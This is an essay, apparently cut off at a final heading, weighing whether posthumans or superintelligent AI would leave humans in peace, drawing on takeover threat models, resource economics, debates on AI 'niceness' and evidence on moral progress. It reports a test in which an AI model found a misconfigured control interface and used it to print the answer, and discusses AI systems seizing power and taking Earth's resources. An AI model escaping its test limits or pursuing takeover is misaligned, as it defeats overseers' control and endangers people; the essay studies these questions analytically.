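# Would posthumans or advanced AI systems be ethical enough to separate peacefully from humans?

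## The claim that successors would leave humans in peace

A posthuman is a being descended from humans whose basic capacities far exceed those of any present human. Writers who take the idea seriously expect such beings to come from genetic engineering, from drugs and implants that extend the mind, or from uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. An advanced AI system would reach a similar level through design and training. An AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans in almost every field is usually called artificial superintelligence. Neither posthumans nor superintelligence exist yet, but both prospects raise the worry of what would happen to ordinary humans living alongside something much more capable. Some writers answer that the newcomers would have no wish to harm humans and would go their own way. Part of the appeal of that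 answer is the thought that beings so far ahead of humans in everything else ought to be ahead in ethics too.

"Successors" here means any population, posthuman or artificial, that comes after present humans and is much more capable than they are. Roden's *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* offers a philosophical reason to group the two. It separates narrow descent, which runs through sexual reproduction, from wide descent. A wide descendant is anything that a process of copying or production makes out of an earlier wide descendant, or out of any part of the larger system that humans form with their technology and culture. On that definition, an AI system is a descendant of humanity, just as a grandchild is. The word "successors" does not imply that humans have gone or have handed anything over, though some current usage does imply a handover. Tech Policy Press' *digital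 eugenics and the extinction of humanity* quotes a definition of a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly see it, and not humanity, control the government. People who hope for such a successor want a transfer of power, which is different from wanting successors to leave humans alone.

Posthumans and AI systems would start out as different kinds of successor. Posthumans would begin with human values and instincts, including the bad ones, and the earliest would have unenhanced relatives. An AI system would begin with whatever its training had produced. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) lists eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, but has little confidence in one of them, favouring its own bloodline, because care for parents and offspring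 is rooted in biology and human society. Humans probably could not claim privileges from such a system merely because they had built it.

### What counts as peaceful separation

Peaceful separation is an outcome in which successors and humans live apart, without killing, conquest or expulsion, and humans keep enough to live on and run their own affairs. The two populations could share a continent if they had little to do with each other and neither governed the other. Moving humans to a reserve that successors chose for them after taking the rest of the land would not qualify, because that is expulsion even if nobody dies. Nor would an outcome in which humans live comfortably under laws that successors write, because those humans do not run their own affairs.

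The philosopher David Chalmers divided the possible places for humans in a world of superintelligent systems into four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans carry on with little or no contact with the systems, perhaps because one side has moved into a virtual world. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the systems and interact with them as the lesser party. Under integration, humans become superintelligent themselves through enhancement or uploading. Peaceful separation is one form of isolation, but humans whom successors had confined and then ignored would also be isolated. Chalmers was asking which option a self-interested human should want, not which will happen, and isolation did not much appeal to him. He likened it to a cultural and technological isolationism that blinds itself to progress elsewhere, and he preferred integration.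 So even people who expect things to go well may not be hoping for separation.

Leaving humans in peace is easily confused with several other outcomes. One is domination, in which humans live under the successors' rule but can be far from ruined. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that is stronger than humans, greedy, and misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones its makers intended. Where humans cannot get away from it, it takes some but not all of what they make, so they survive more or less as taxpayers.

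Guardianship means ruling humans, or at least supervising them, for their own good. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, records six chains, from five speakers, in which a superintelligence saves humanity from threats that humanity cannot handle alone. This forecast is optimistic, but it hardly describes separation, because a protector able to stop every war and every engineered plague would have to watch the people who might start one, and overrule them. The paper also records four chains, from four speakers, in which machines carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans die, so optimism about the future of intelligence evidently doesn't require humans to be part of it.

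If humans merged with their successors, which Chalmers calls integration, the question of peaceful separation would remain only for the people who refused to merge.

Neglect that ends in extinction can be hard to tell from peaceful separation, because in both cases the successors show no hostility and pay humans little attention. The difference is whether humans keep the resources they need to live. Chalmers imagines a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he does not expect humans to survive it in the long run. Human survival would not be among the system's final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake, so it would have no reason to stop when its projects began to deprive humans of air or farmland.

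A truce maintained only by fear can look exactly like peaceful separation while it lasts, since each side keeps to its own ground to avoid being hurt by the other. If successors grow stronger and humans do not, the successors gradually lose their reason for restraint. Fear can also cause war, because a party that cannot rule out an attack has some reason to attack first, whatever it feels about the other. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reports an argument by Totschnig that mutual vulnerability could lead to war between humanity and a generally intelligent AI even if both sides were well disposed.

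### Who predicts it and who predicts the opposite

In *How can we Prevent Transhumans' Violent Behavior Toward Humans?*, the economist Ted Chu (2014) groups robots and genetically modified humans together as transhumans and calls nonviolence the most likely of all scenarios, though not a certainty. Most of his reasons concern resources: transhumans and humans would need different things, could trade, and could spread into different places. He considers it more fundamental that transhumans will evolve new values and motivations. It is unclear whether this supports his forecast, because he also allows that successors as far above humans as humans are above ants may not share what humans call love, freedom or justice. New motivations might remove old causes of violence, such as rivalry for mates, but they might also remove a sense of justice, which presumably helps keep the strong from taking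 what they like.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, expects AI systems to leave Earth. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he predicted that an AI civilisation would set its own goals and, because most resources are in space, expand across the galaxy, where humans cannot follow. In an interview in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that superintelligent systems would be interested mostly in each other, and that people do not kill ants just because they are smarter than ants. That is true, but people do destroy ants' nests when they build on a site without checking for them.

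Schmidhuber's forecast does not depend on moral progress. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that all attempts to make sure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed", since many users will give such systems many different goals, often in conflict with human ones. He expects physics and the supply of resources to determine which systems multiply, and the survivors to define in hindsight which values were good. Someone who accepts all this can still think humans are fairly safe, but only on the assumption that humans will not obstruct any of these systems.

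In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argue that cloning would lead to attempts to make "better" children, and that success would produce a new species or subspecies of posthumans. These posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as inferior, even as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Humans might see the danger and kill the posthumans first. Because Annas and colleagues consider this potential for genocide predictable, they describe species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction, and they propose a treaty against reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic modification.

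The support for that strong conclusion is rather thin. The prediction rests on the view that human rights derive from common membership of one species, so that anyone who splits the species endangers the foundation of those rights. The bioethicist James Hughes, in IEET's *Humanism for personhood*, attacks that view as "human-racism" and would base rights on personhood instead, which humans and posthumans could share. Even if Annas and colleagues are right about where human rights come from, it would not follow that posthumans would probably kill or enslave anyone, because other grounds for restraint could remain. The remark by Annas and colleagues about a first strike by humans is harder to dismiss, because even perfectly ethical successors could find themselves in a war that frightened humans had started.

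*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a pessimistic school of thought that considers a superintelligence outside human control incompatible with human life. Its members hold that switching on such a system before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, would be irreversible and would almost certainly end human civilisation. Their argument does not depend on the system having contempt for humans as an inferior species.

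Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) raise a more limited doubt in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, based on how developers now build AI systems. The prevailing method treats the world as a fixed source of feedback, but once a system is in use, other people and systems adjust to it, so the world no longer matches the one it learned from. Skill at solving tasks therefore does not bring skill at cooperation, which Trivedi and colleagues understand as the process by which several parties with interlocking interests settle on one of many possible arrangements. Separation would need such an arrangement about who lives where and who keeps what. The researchers are arguing for a change in research methods in a position paper, so their doubt applies to systems built in the present way and leaves open what others might do.

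### The argument from better ethics

Neither Chu nor Schmidhuber rests the case mainly on successors being good. The hope that they would be good is nonetheless a common one, and it is easier to assess once its steps are written out:

1. Successors will hold truer moral beliefs than present humans do.
2. They will act on those beliefs.
3. Those beliefs will tell them to leave humans alone.
4. The values will survive from one generation of successors to the next.
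5. Circumstances will not override them.

If all five conditions hold for every group of successors that could do serious harm, peaceful separation more or less follows, provided humans allow it. The argument has a gap if any one of the conditions fails.

Moral beliefs can be "truer" only if there are moral truths, and even then a more capable mind may not get closer to them. Van Belle considers a principle of increasing morality, by which more conscious beings would have more compassion, more fairness and more care for weaker species, but he rates it low, citing the old observation that power corrupts. He has high confidence in a related principle, that such beings would draw finer moral distinctions, for example by judging individual people apart from humanity as a whole. However, they could draw these distinctions and still do wrong. The ratings are his own, offered to invite debate, and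 he gives no empirical evidence for them. Roden raises the possibility that posthumans might have experiences so unlike human ones, perhaps without any sense of being a lasting self, that no human ethical framework could evaluate their lives. Humans might then be unable to tell whether posthumans' moral beliefs were truer or only different.

Successors might believe they should leave humans in peace and still not act on that belief. The best-known reason for doubting that they would is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

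No one knows what truer beliefs would imply about humans, and the principles on Van Belle's list could lead to different outcomes. He includes, with high confidence, a precautionary principle, under which a superintelligence would protect beings whose sentience is lower or uncertain. With equal confidence, he includes a gradualist principle, under which it would put its own needs above theirs. A being that held both might look after humans conscientiously and still take most of the land. It might also protect humans so closely that it became their guardian.

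Successors would presumably build or raise successors of their own, so their values would have to survive from one generation to the next. Chalmers points out that even systems that meant to pass on their values could fail to, because saving the world in a crisis might require them to create a more powerful system immediately, with no time to get its values right. Circumstances matter too, since in Totschnig's example well-disposed parties go to war even though nothing is wrong with their values.

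Van Belle is highly confident that a community of superior minds would vary more in its morals than humanity does, with the worst of them capable of more malice than humans can imagine and the best of more goodness. If he is right, showing that successors would be ethical on average is not enough, because a few exceptions might be enough to harm humans unless the better ones were willing to stop them. If the better ones did step in, humans would again be living under protection.

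### A route that needs no ethics

Successors might leave humans in peace because the two groups did not compete for anything. This argument does not depend on any premise about moral truth, and it would work equally well whether the successors were saintly or wholly amoral. Chu and Schmidhuber mostly rely on this argument.

The argument from lack of competition differs from another appeal to self-interest, that successors would spare humans because humans are useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence's treatment of humans depends on its incentives. Where several such systems rule different places and people can move between them, a system that takes too much from its people drives them away and loses future income. Where people are trapped, they can threaten to produce only what they need for subsistence. Robbing them would then be pointless,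 and a patient superintelligence would do better to pay them in advance. If this reasoning is sound, a stronger, selfish party need not take everything. But it supports trade rather than separation. A superintelligence that holds back because it wants what humans make has a motive to keep them close, and that motive would disappear if it learned to make those things more cheaply itself. Lack of competition gives successors no reason to attack humans, but also no reason to take care not to harm them.

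### How much "likely" demands

Chu calls peaceful separation "the most likely of all scenarios", which is a weaker claim than it sounds. With six or seven possible outcomes, the most likely one could have a probability of only 30 per cent, and would still probably not happen. "Likely" ordinarily means a probability above one half, which is hard to establish with an argument that has five premises.

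If someone gives each of the ethical argument's five premises a probability of 0.8, and the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. For this to exceed one half with equally probable premises, each needs a probability above about 0.87. At 0.9 each, the joint probability is 0.59, but few people who have thought about moral truth or the behaviour of minds that do not yet exist would claim to be 90 per cent sure of any of the premises.

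The premises are not independent. If each of the five has a probability of 0.8 and nothing is known about how they are connected, the probability that all five hold could be anywhere from zero, if exactly one fails in every case, to 0.8, if they all hold or fail together. Some premises probably make others more likely. Makers careful enough to give a system sound moral beliefs would probably also make sure that it acted on them and passed them on. Other premises make each other less likely, because successors reach truer beliefs by revising the ones they started with, and a population that keeps revising its values is not sure to keep them. A better method is to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying those five figures gives the probability that all the premises hold without assuming independence, though the figures are still guesses.

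Even if the ethical argument fails, successors might still leave humans in peace, because they have no use for what humans have or for some reason nobody has thought of. Let E be the probability that all five premises hold, and R the probability of peaceful separation if they do not. The total probability of peaceful separation is then E + (1 − E) × R. If E is 0.33, the total passes one half once R is above roughly 0.26. Someone who gives the other routes at least that chance can therefore be quite doubtful about the ethics of successors and still think peaceful separation more likely than not.

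## Whether successors would need what humans use

Chu argues that successors are extremely unlikely to compete closely with humans, because minds with drastically different motivations do not compete. He cites Gause's law from ecology, which he describes as the principle that competition is greatest between species with identical needs. Ecologists usually state the law more strongly, holding that two species that live off the same scarce resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely, because the one that uses it slightly better eventually crowds out the other.

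The law does not quite support Chu. It concerns species with the same needs, and leaves open how much species compete when their needs differ but overlap. An oak and a wildflower have very different needs, but the oak can still kill the wildflower by shading it. Chu also infers different needs from different motivations, which does not follow. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Everything could be a red cube, but the two still conflict if there is too little energy for both projects. Energy, matter and space are useful for almost any large goal.

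The first posthumans would presumably still eat, drink and live in houses, so by Gause's law they would be the closest competitors humans have ever had. An AI system would not need food or housing, but it would need electricity, metals, cooling and space for its machines. It could still compete with humans for land, since a field that grows wheat could be used for solar panels instead.

Chu adds that fighting makes sense only when taking something uses fewer resources than trading for it. That is roughly right for a selfish party, but it protects humans less as successors grow stronger. A selfish successor trades as long as force would use more resources than humans ask for in exchange. As the successor grows more powerful, force takes fewer resources, but nothing makes the amount humans ask for fall at the same rate.

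He also expects distance to prevent conflict. Beings designed for the ocean, the desert or outer space could move there easily and would have little reason to want the places where humans live. However, a growing population could settle the desert and still expand into other places. Oceans and deserts are also parts of the planet that humans depend on, so heavy industry on the sea floor could ruin fisheries even if no one invaded a coast. The argument is stronger for outer space, because almost all resources are there.

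### The price of Earth's sunlight

According to Chu, humanity uses about as much energy in a year as sunlight brings to the upper atmosphere in an hour. Earth therefore receives nearly nine thousand times as much energy as people use. In the speech that TelecomTV reported, Schmidhuber pointed out that Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and he thought AI would take only a few hundred thousand years to spread across the galaxy. A civilisation with those prospects would seem to have little reason to bother with Earth.

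His figure is easy to check. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance *d* its light is spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share of sunlight that Earth intercepts is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)².

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Its radius, *R*, is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and its distance from the Sun, *d*, is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, so the fraction it intercepts, (*R*/2*d*)², is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

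That leaves a great deal for everyone else, but steady growth would use it up surprisingly quickly. Going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's entire output takes about 44 doublings. That would take roughly a thousand years at 3 per cent growth a year, or 44 years for an economy that doubled every year. Successors that kept growing would eventually have to decide whether to take Earth's share as well.

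Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thinks successors would take what humans use. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) replies to people who think the solar system is big enough for superintelligences to leave Earth alone. He imagines superintelligences building a Dyson shell, a set of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. Leaving a gap so that Earth still got daylight would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light. The same share of the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he would do it only if he wanted to.

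Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in the example. Another thought the example should use a different request, since humans would be asking to keep something they already had. Both are fair objections to the example, and Arnault might well pay $77 to save a harmless species. But he would pay because he cared about the species or about looking generous, which supports Yudkowsky's point. Yudkowsky also remarks that if successors did care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone.

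The comparison with a fortune can also mislead in the other direction, by making the sacrifice seem too small. Giving up a tiny share of one's wealth is a tiny sacrifice only if extra wealth is worth less the more one has. This is mostly true for humans. A poor family may need $77 for a week's food, while Arnault would not notice losing it. But a successor that wanted as many copies of some object as possible would value the last unit of energy as much as the first. It could make the same number of objects from the light that Earth intercepts whether it owned one star or a million, so owning more stars would not make it more willing to give up that light.

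### What humans could offer in return

Perhaps humans could trade for their sunlight. A party that is worse at everything can still trade profitably with one that is better at everything, as long as they differ in what they are *relatively* good at. Economists have known this principle, called comparative advantage, since David Ricardo described it two centuries ago. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch.

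| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours without trade | 18 + 8 = 26 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| What it makes with trade | 15 hot dogs, 60 buns | 45 hot dogs, no buns |
| Hours with trade | 9 + 16 = 25 | 45 |

Freedonia sends 30 buns to Sylvania and gets 15 hot dogs back, so both countries end up with the 30 of each that they wanted. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five. The trade works because the labour needed to make one hot dog could make 2.25 buns in Freedonia but only 1.5 in Sylvania. Any exchange rate between those two, such as the two buns per hot dog in the example, leaves both better off.

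The arithmetic is correct, but it compares trade only with no trade, and in both cases the Sylvanians survive and keep their land. Comparative advantage does not rule out a larger gain from conquest. Freedonia's whole gain from trading is one hour in 26. If seizing Sylvania's land would save it two hours, after accounting for losses from the war, a selfish Freedonia would do better to seize the land.

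Comparative advantage also does not guarantee the weaker party a living wage. When cars and tractors spread, horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things but lost most of their jobs, because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Owners sent many of them to slaughter. Humans need light, water and land. To earn these in an open market, they would have to turn a given amount of sunlight into something successors valued more than what successors could make from it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if humans could do this, and he is probably right if successors can build machines for any purpose. Humans might instead live on rent as owners of the Earth, but only if successors respected the property of people too weak to defend it.

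Very unequal species can benefit each other. Humans could wipe out honeybees in many places but have good reason not to, because bees pollinate crops. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys and leave the young alone. The usual explanation is that rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys, and the monkeys may get some protection from other predators. So a large difference in power does not by itself lead to killing. In each case, though, the weaker species provides something that the stronger one cannot yet get more easily elsewhere, and a farmer with a cheap and reliable pollinating machine would have less reason to protect bees.

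### Successors with limited wants

A successor with modest wants would not need the resources humans use. Grace uses this possibility against the usual argument that advanced AI would try to control everything. That argument best fits an agent that always maximises some long-term quantity. An agent with an easily satisfied goal, or one that cares only about the near future, has much less reason to gather resources. For example, someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend the time making a fortune to invest in playing better chess. Grace also describes systems that push towards a result in familiar situations without looking for new ways to achieve it. Such a program could run a company well without ever considering rebuilding the world to raise the company's profits.

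Yudkowsky replies, in part, that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can solve hard problems, and he thinks training them to do so makes them tenacious. He cites a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine that ran the test, and used it to launch a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer.

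The episode is good evidence of persistence, but persisting in a task is different from wanting unlimited resources. Yudkowsky's example of a chess program that contests every pawn shows the difference, since the program has no goals beyond the board. He addresses this gap with two more technical replies. The first is that a lazy agent might find it easiest to build a servant that was not lazy. The second is that if training gave a system a hundred different wants, at least one would probably have no upper limit, so the system could always do a little better with more energy. The second reply is plausible for a system that weighs all its wants together over the whole future, but Grace doubts that such systems would do this.

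The number of successors is a more serious difficulty. People who stop working after their first million do not prevent others from becoming billionaires, and a single expansionist group would be enough to build the shell. If each of a hundred independent groups had a 99 per cent chance of having limited wants, the chance that all of them did would be about 37 per cent. Schmidhuber also predicts, in the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, that resources will decide which goals let AI systems multiply. Systems that want more will tend to acquire more and make more copies of themselves, so a population that began mostly content might not stay that way. The contented majority could restrain the others, but they would need a reason to make the effort.

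Even a modest want can cause a fight if someone stands in its way. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants with hunger, which is easy to satisfy and compatible with being a good person. Yet almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Stable societies therefore try to let people meet their basic needs by cooperating, and developers could do the same for AI systems. This policy is sensible while humans still have something to give them. But the paper acknowledges that meeting the basic needs of people who fundamentally oppose a regime can make it less stable, since they no longer have to struggle to get by.

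### Successors that care a little

Sparing humans would take so small a share of successors' resources that they would not have to care much about humans to do it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints their exchange. Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping existing weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans as a whole spend well over a millionth. They kill cows when that meaningfully helps with something else, but not for arbitrarily small gains. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to him about 90 per cent confident that an AI's share would be under a trillionth, which he found strange because the only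 highly intelligent species anyone has observed is at least a million times kinder.

Christiano also gives reasons to expect some kindness in AI systems. Training rewards them for treating humans well, and they learn by imitating humans, who are somewhat kind. There would also be little pressure to remove kindness that takes almost no resources. But he concedes that evolution shaped human kindness while humans were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become cleverer. Long training on cases where kindness was a serious liability would, he says, eventually remove it.

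Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness is full of accidental details, and that a very different mind would have different ones and end up far from anything humans would call nice. Yudkowsky had listed about ten features of human history that made people kind, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict others. Christiano argued from the same list that if ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and other minds will probably have some of them. Kindness would be more of a fluke if it had needed all ten together, but nobody had shown that it did.

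Soares's better objection is about what an AI that cared slightly about humans would care about. It might give humans whatever they wished for, and perhaps only the most careful would survive their own wishes. Or it might improve them until they were no longer recognisable. He suspects that humans who met a young alien species would do something similar, trying to teach it friendship as well as granting its desires. Christiano answered that when ordinary people try to help someone and find that the person hates the proposed help, they try something else. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. This does little to support peaceful separation, because warped humans would not be running their own affairs.

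Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, doubted that slight kindness would survive long reflection. He thought a mind that examined why it was kind might see no reason to favour beings already alive over better ones it could create. Christiano did not believe that reflection would make humans lose 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures. Neither had evidence about the effects of very long reflection.

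Humans might also have to share the budget with many other claimants. At Christiano's figure of a millionth, Earth's sunlight would take only about 1/2,200 of what successors set aside for weaker beings. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI asking why humans deserve a planet more than all the earlier generations of AI, each of which would want one too. If there were more than about 2,200 equal claims, not everyone could get a planet. Humans would then need successors that cared about them in particular, or that thought a place's present inhabitants had a special claim to it.

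In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates whether AI systems that had seized power, with goals their makers did not intend, would have reason to keep humans alive. He gives an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to do so and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that they would have one and it would be enough. A commenter who shared many of his intuitions put the chance that the systems would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The two accept the same basic argument, so such a large disagreement suggests that the figures rest mostly on intuition. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

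A successor could keep humans alive and still take Earth from them. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the available resources. He thinks it would take fewer resources to keep people in a shelter while industry destroyed the biosphere, and fewer still to keep them only as uploads, perhaps a trillionth. A successor that cared just enough to prevent human extinction might choose whichever method used the least.

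### The cost of waiting

The sunlight calculation assumes that successors have already finished a shell around the Sun. They would probably start building it on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations already are. Plants, animals and soil are also a store of energy and material. A wholly indifferent successor would use both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as each yielded more than collecting it used up. Sparing humans would therefore slow the early work, since industry on a habitable planet has to limit its heat and pollution.

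Greenblatt expects keeping humans alive would probably slow successors' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything they could eventually reach. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If distant resources become unreachable over roughly ten billion years, a month is less than a hundred-billionth of that time, so a patient successor would lose very little by waiting.

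An impatient successor would lose much more by waiting. If it valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.8 per cent of the total value, millions of times more than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. This complicates the hope that successors will have short-term goals. An agent that cares mostly about the near future has less reason to conquer the galaxy, and Greenblatt thinks it is less likely to attempt a takeover at all, but if it did want Earth's materials, it would want them immediately.

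Competition could also make waiting risky. If two equal rivals each double their industry every month and one pauses for a month to protect the oceans, its share of the total falls from half to a third. The other, now ahead, might then be able to take the rest. Even if all the successors cared slightly about humans, they could still ruin the Earth in such a race unless they agreed to slow down together. Whichever one stopped first could lose an enormous amount, although a joint slowdown would set them back very little.

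Levin disagrees with Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. He thinks growing industry is unlikely to kill humans incidentally while they stand by, because they would fight back unless they had lost all their power almost at once. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, successors would have to defeat humans to take Earth, which might deter weak successors but not overwhelmingly strong ones. Even successors that needed nothing on Earth might attack out of fear of what humans could build later.

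Abundant resources in space can let successors leave humans alone while giving up little, at least if the successors are patient, not racing each other, and content with less than everything. But abundance does not give them a reason to leave humans alone. Successors with limited wants would have much less reason to take Earth, but this would protect humans only while every powerful group had such wants. Trade would help only while humans could supply something worth the resources needed to support them. Otherwise, successors would have to care about humans at least slightly, and in a way that respected what humans themselves wanted. This would require much less than having truer moral beliefs than ours, but it would still depend on the successors' values.

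## What moral progress is and what has caused it

People who expect successors to have good values often point to history. In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world, European courts tortured suspects, and almost nobody could vote. They expect more capable beings to continue the improvement since then. Whether successors would do so depends on what caused it. If the cause was better reasoning, it could work at least as well in successors as in humans. But if the cause was prosperity, trade or protest, it worked among humans who needed one another, and successors might not need humans.

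### Progress in belief, conduct and institutions

Moral progress is a change in beliefs, conduct or institutions that makes them morally better. These need not change together. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) examines Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already considered slavery immoral, but no significant group pressed for action against it until the early 1780s. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's colonies. Slave traders sailed under other flags, however, and from 1811 to 1850 ships still carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic every decade.

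Conduct can also improve without beliefs improving. Falling murder rates are imperfect evidence of better conduct, because some of the fall comes from better surgery, which saves stabbing victims without making anyone less violent. Humans living beside successors would have more reason to care about what the successors did and what their institutions allowed than about what they believed.

According to the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), a plausible judgement of moral progress needs plausible moral criteria and good evidence that a change met them. People can agree on the evidence and still disagree about the criteria. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the example of smaller families. Hardly anyone regards these as a moral decline, but total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest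 sum of wellbeing, and by that standard the fall in birth rates has arguably been an enormous loss. The United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman.

In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how anyone can know, without assuming that present beliefs are right, that people in the nineteenth century learned something about slavery and did not just change their minds. Her answer, restated in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), is to examine how the change came about. If people corrected a bias, or tried a new way of living and learned from the result, there is reason to think the new norm is better. This helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as a bias. A slaveholder's financial interest in slavery clearly does, but a parent's special concern for their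 own child is harder to classify.

Moral progress may also have no single scale. Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that it comes in several types that can't be reduced to one another, so a society could become more honest and more cruel in the same decade. The type that matters most here is the widening of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts. Posthumans or AI systems could surpass humans in every other virtue and still not count human interests.

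### The evidence on violence and values

The best-known evidence that people's conduct has improved is the decline in violence over thousands of years described in Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). The philosopher Michael Huemer relies on the same evidence in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He cites estimates that in small-scale societies other people cause between 10 and 30 per cent of all deaths. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 in recent times. The prehistoric figures are the least reliable, because they come from only sixteen archaeological sites, and archaeologists may be more likely to study sites with many broken skulls. The European murder rates come from much better records.

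War is harder to measure because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb use data on about two thousand years of war to estimate that wars killing at least ten million people come more than a century apart on average. They argue that the decades since 1945 are therefore too short to show a change. A rough calculation supports this. If such wars arrive at random once a century on average, the chance of seeing none in the 81 years since 1945 is e^(−0.81), about 44 per cent. It would take about 300 years without such a war for that chance to fall to 5 per cent.

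The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion from different data in *Only the Dead* (2019). He counted how often states began using force against each other, relative to the number of pairs of states in a position to fight. The rate rose during the Cold War and fell after it, with no general decline over two centuries. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to grow into huge ones.

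Pinker has replied that he was describing the past and never claimed that another great war was impossible. Objections about rare giant wars also don't affect his evidence on murder, torture and execution. On war itself, *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, 2020) analysed deaths in 95 wars between states and found that they probably became less deadly around 1950. It included wars of all sizes, whereas other researchers had concentrated on the largest. Recent years have been worse. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

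Murder has declined in Europe, but the evidence that war has declined is disputed. Even a real decline in war would not show that values had improved. Nuclear weapons have given the great powers a strong reason not to fight each other, so the long peace between them may be due only to fear.

Surveys measure values more directly. The World Values Survey has recorded people's views on religion, authority, tolerance and trust in many countries since 1981. Moorhouse and MacAskill summarise its main finding, which is that as societies industrialise and then move into knowledge-based work, people defer less to religion and authority (a shift from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values) and care less about bare security and more about choosing how to live (a shift from "survival" to "self-expression" values). Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that different moral views seem to be broadly converging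 on liberal democratic values.

That last claim looks doubtful. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed the survey's answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 in *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024). They found that countries' values had diverged, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest, though neighbouring countries had become more alike. Democracy has also declined. Huemer, whose data end around 2013, wrote that it appeared "poised to take over the globe", but at the end of 2024 the V-Dem Institute counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in two decades that autocracies had been in the majority.

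A decade of decline has not undone two centuries of improvement, and no country has made slavery legal again. But the decline is evidence against a steady force that pushes every society in the same direction.

### Reason and moral truth

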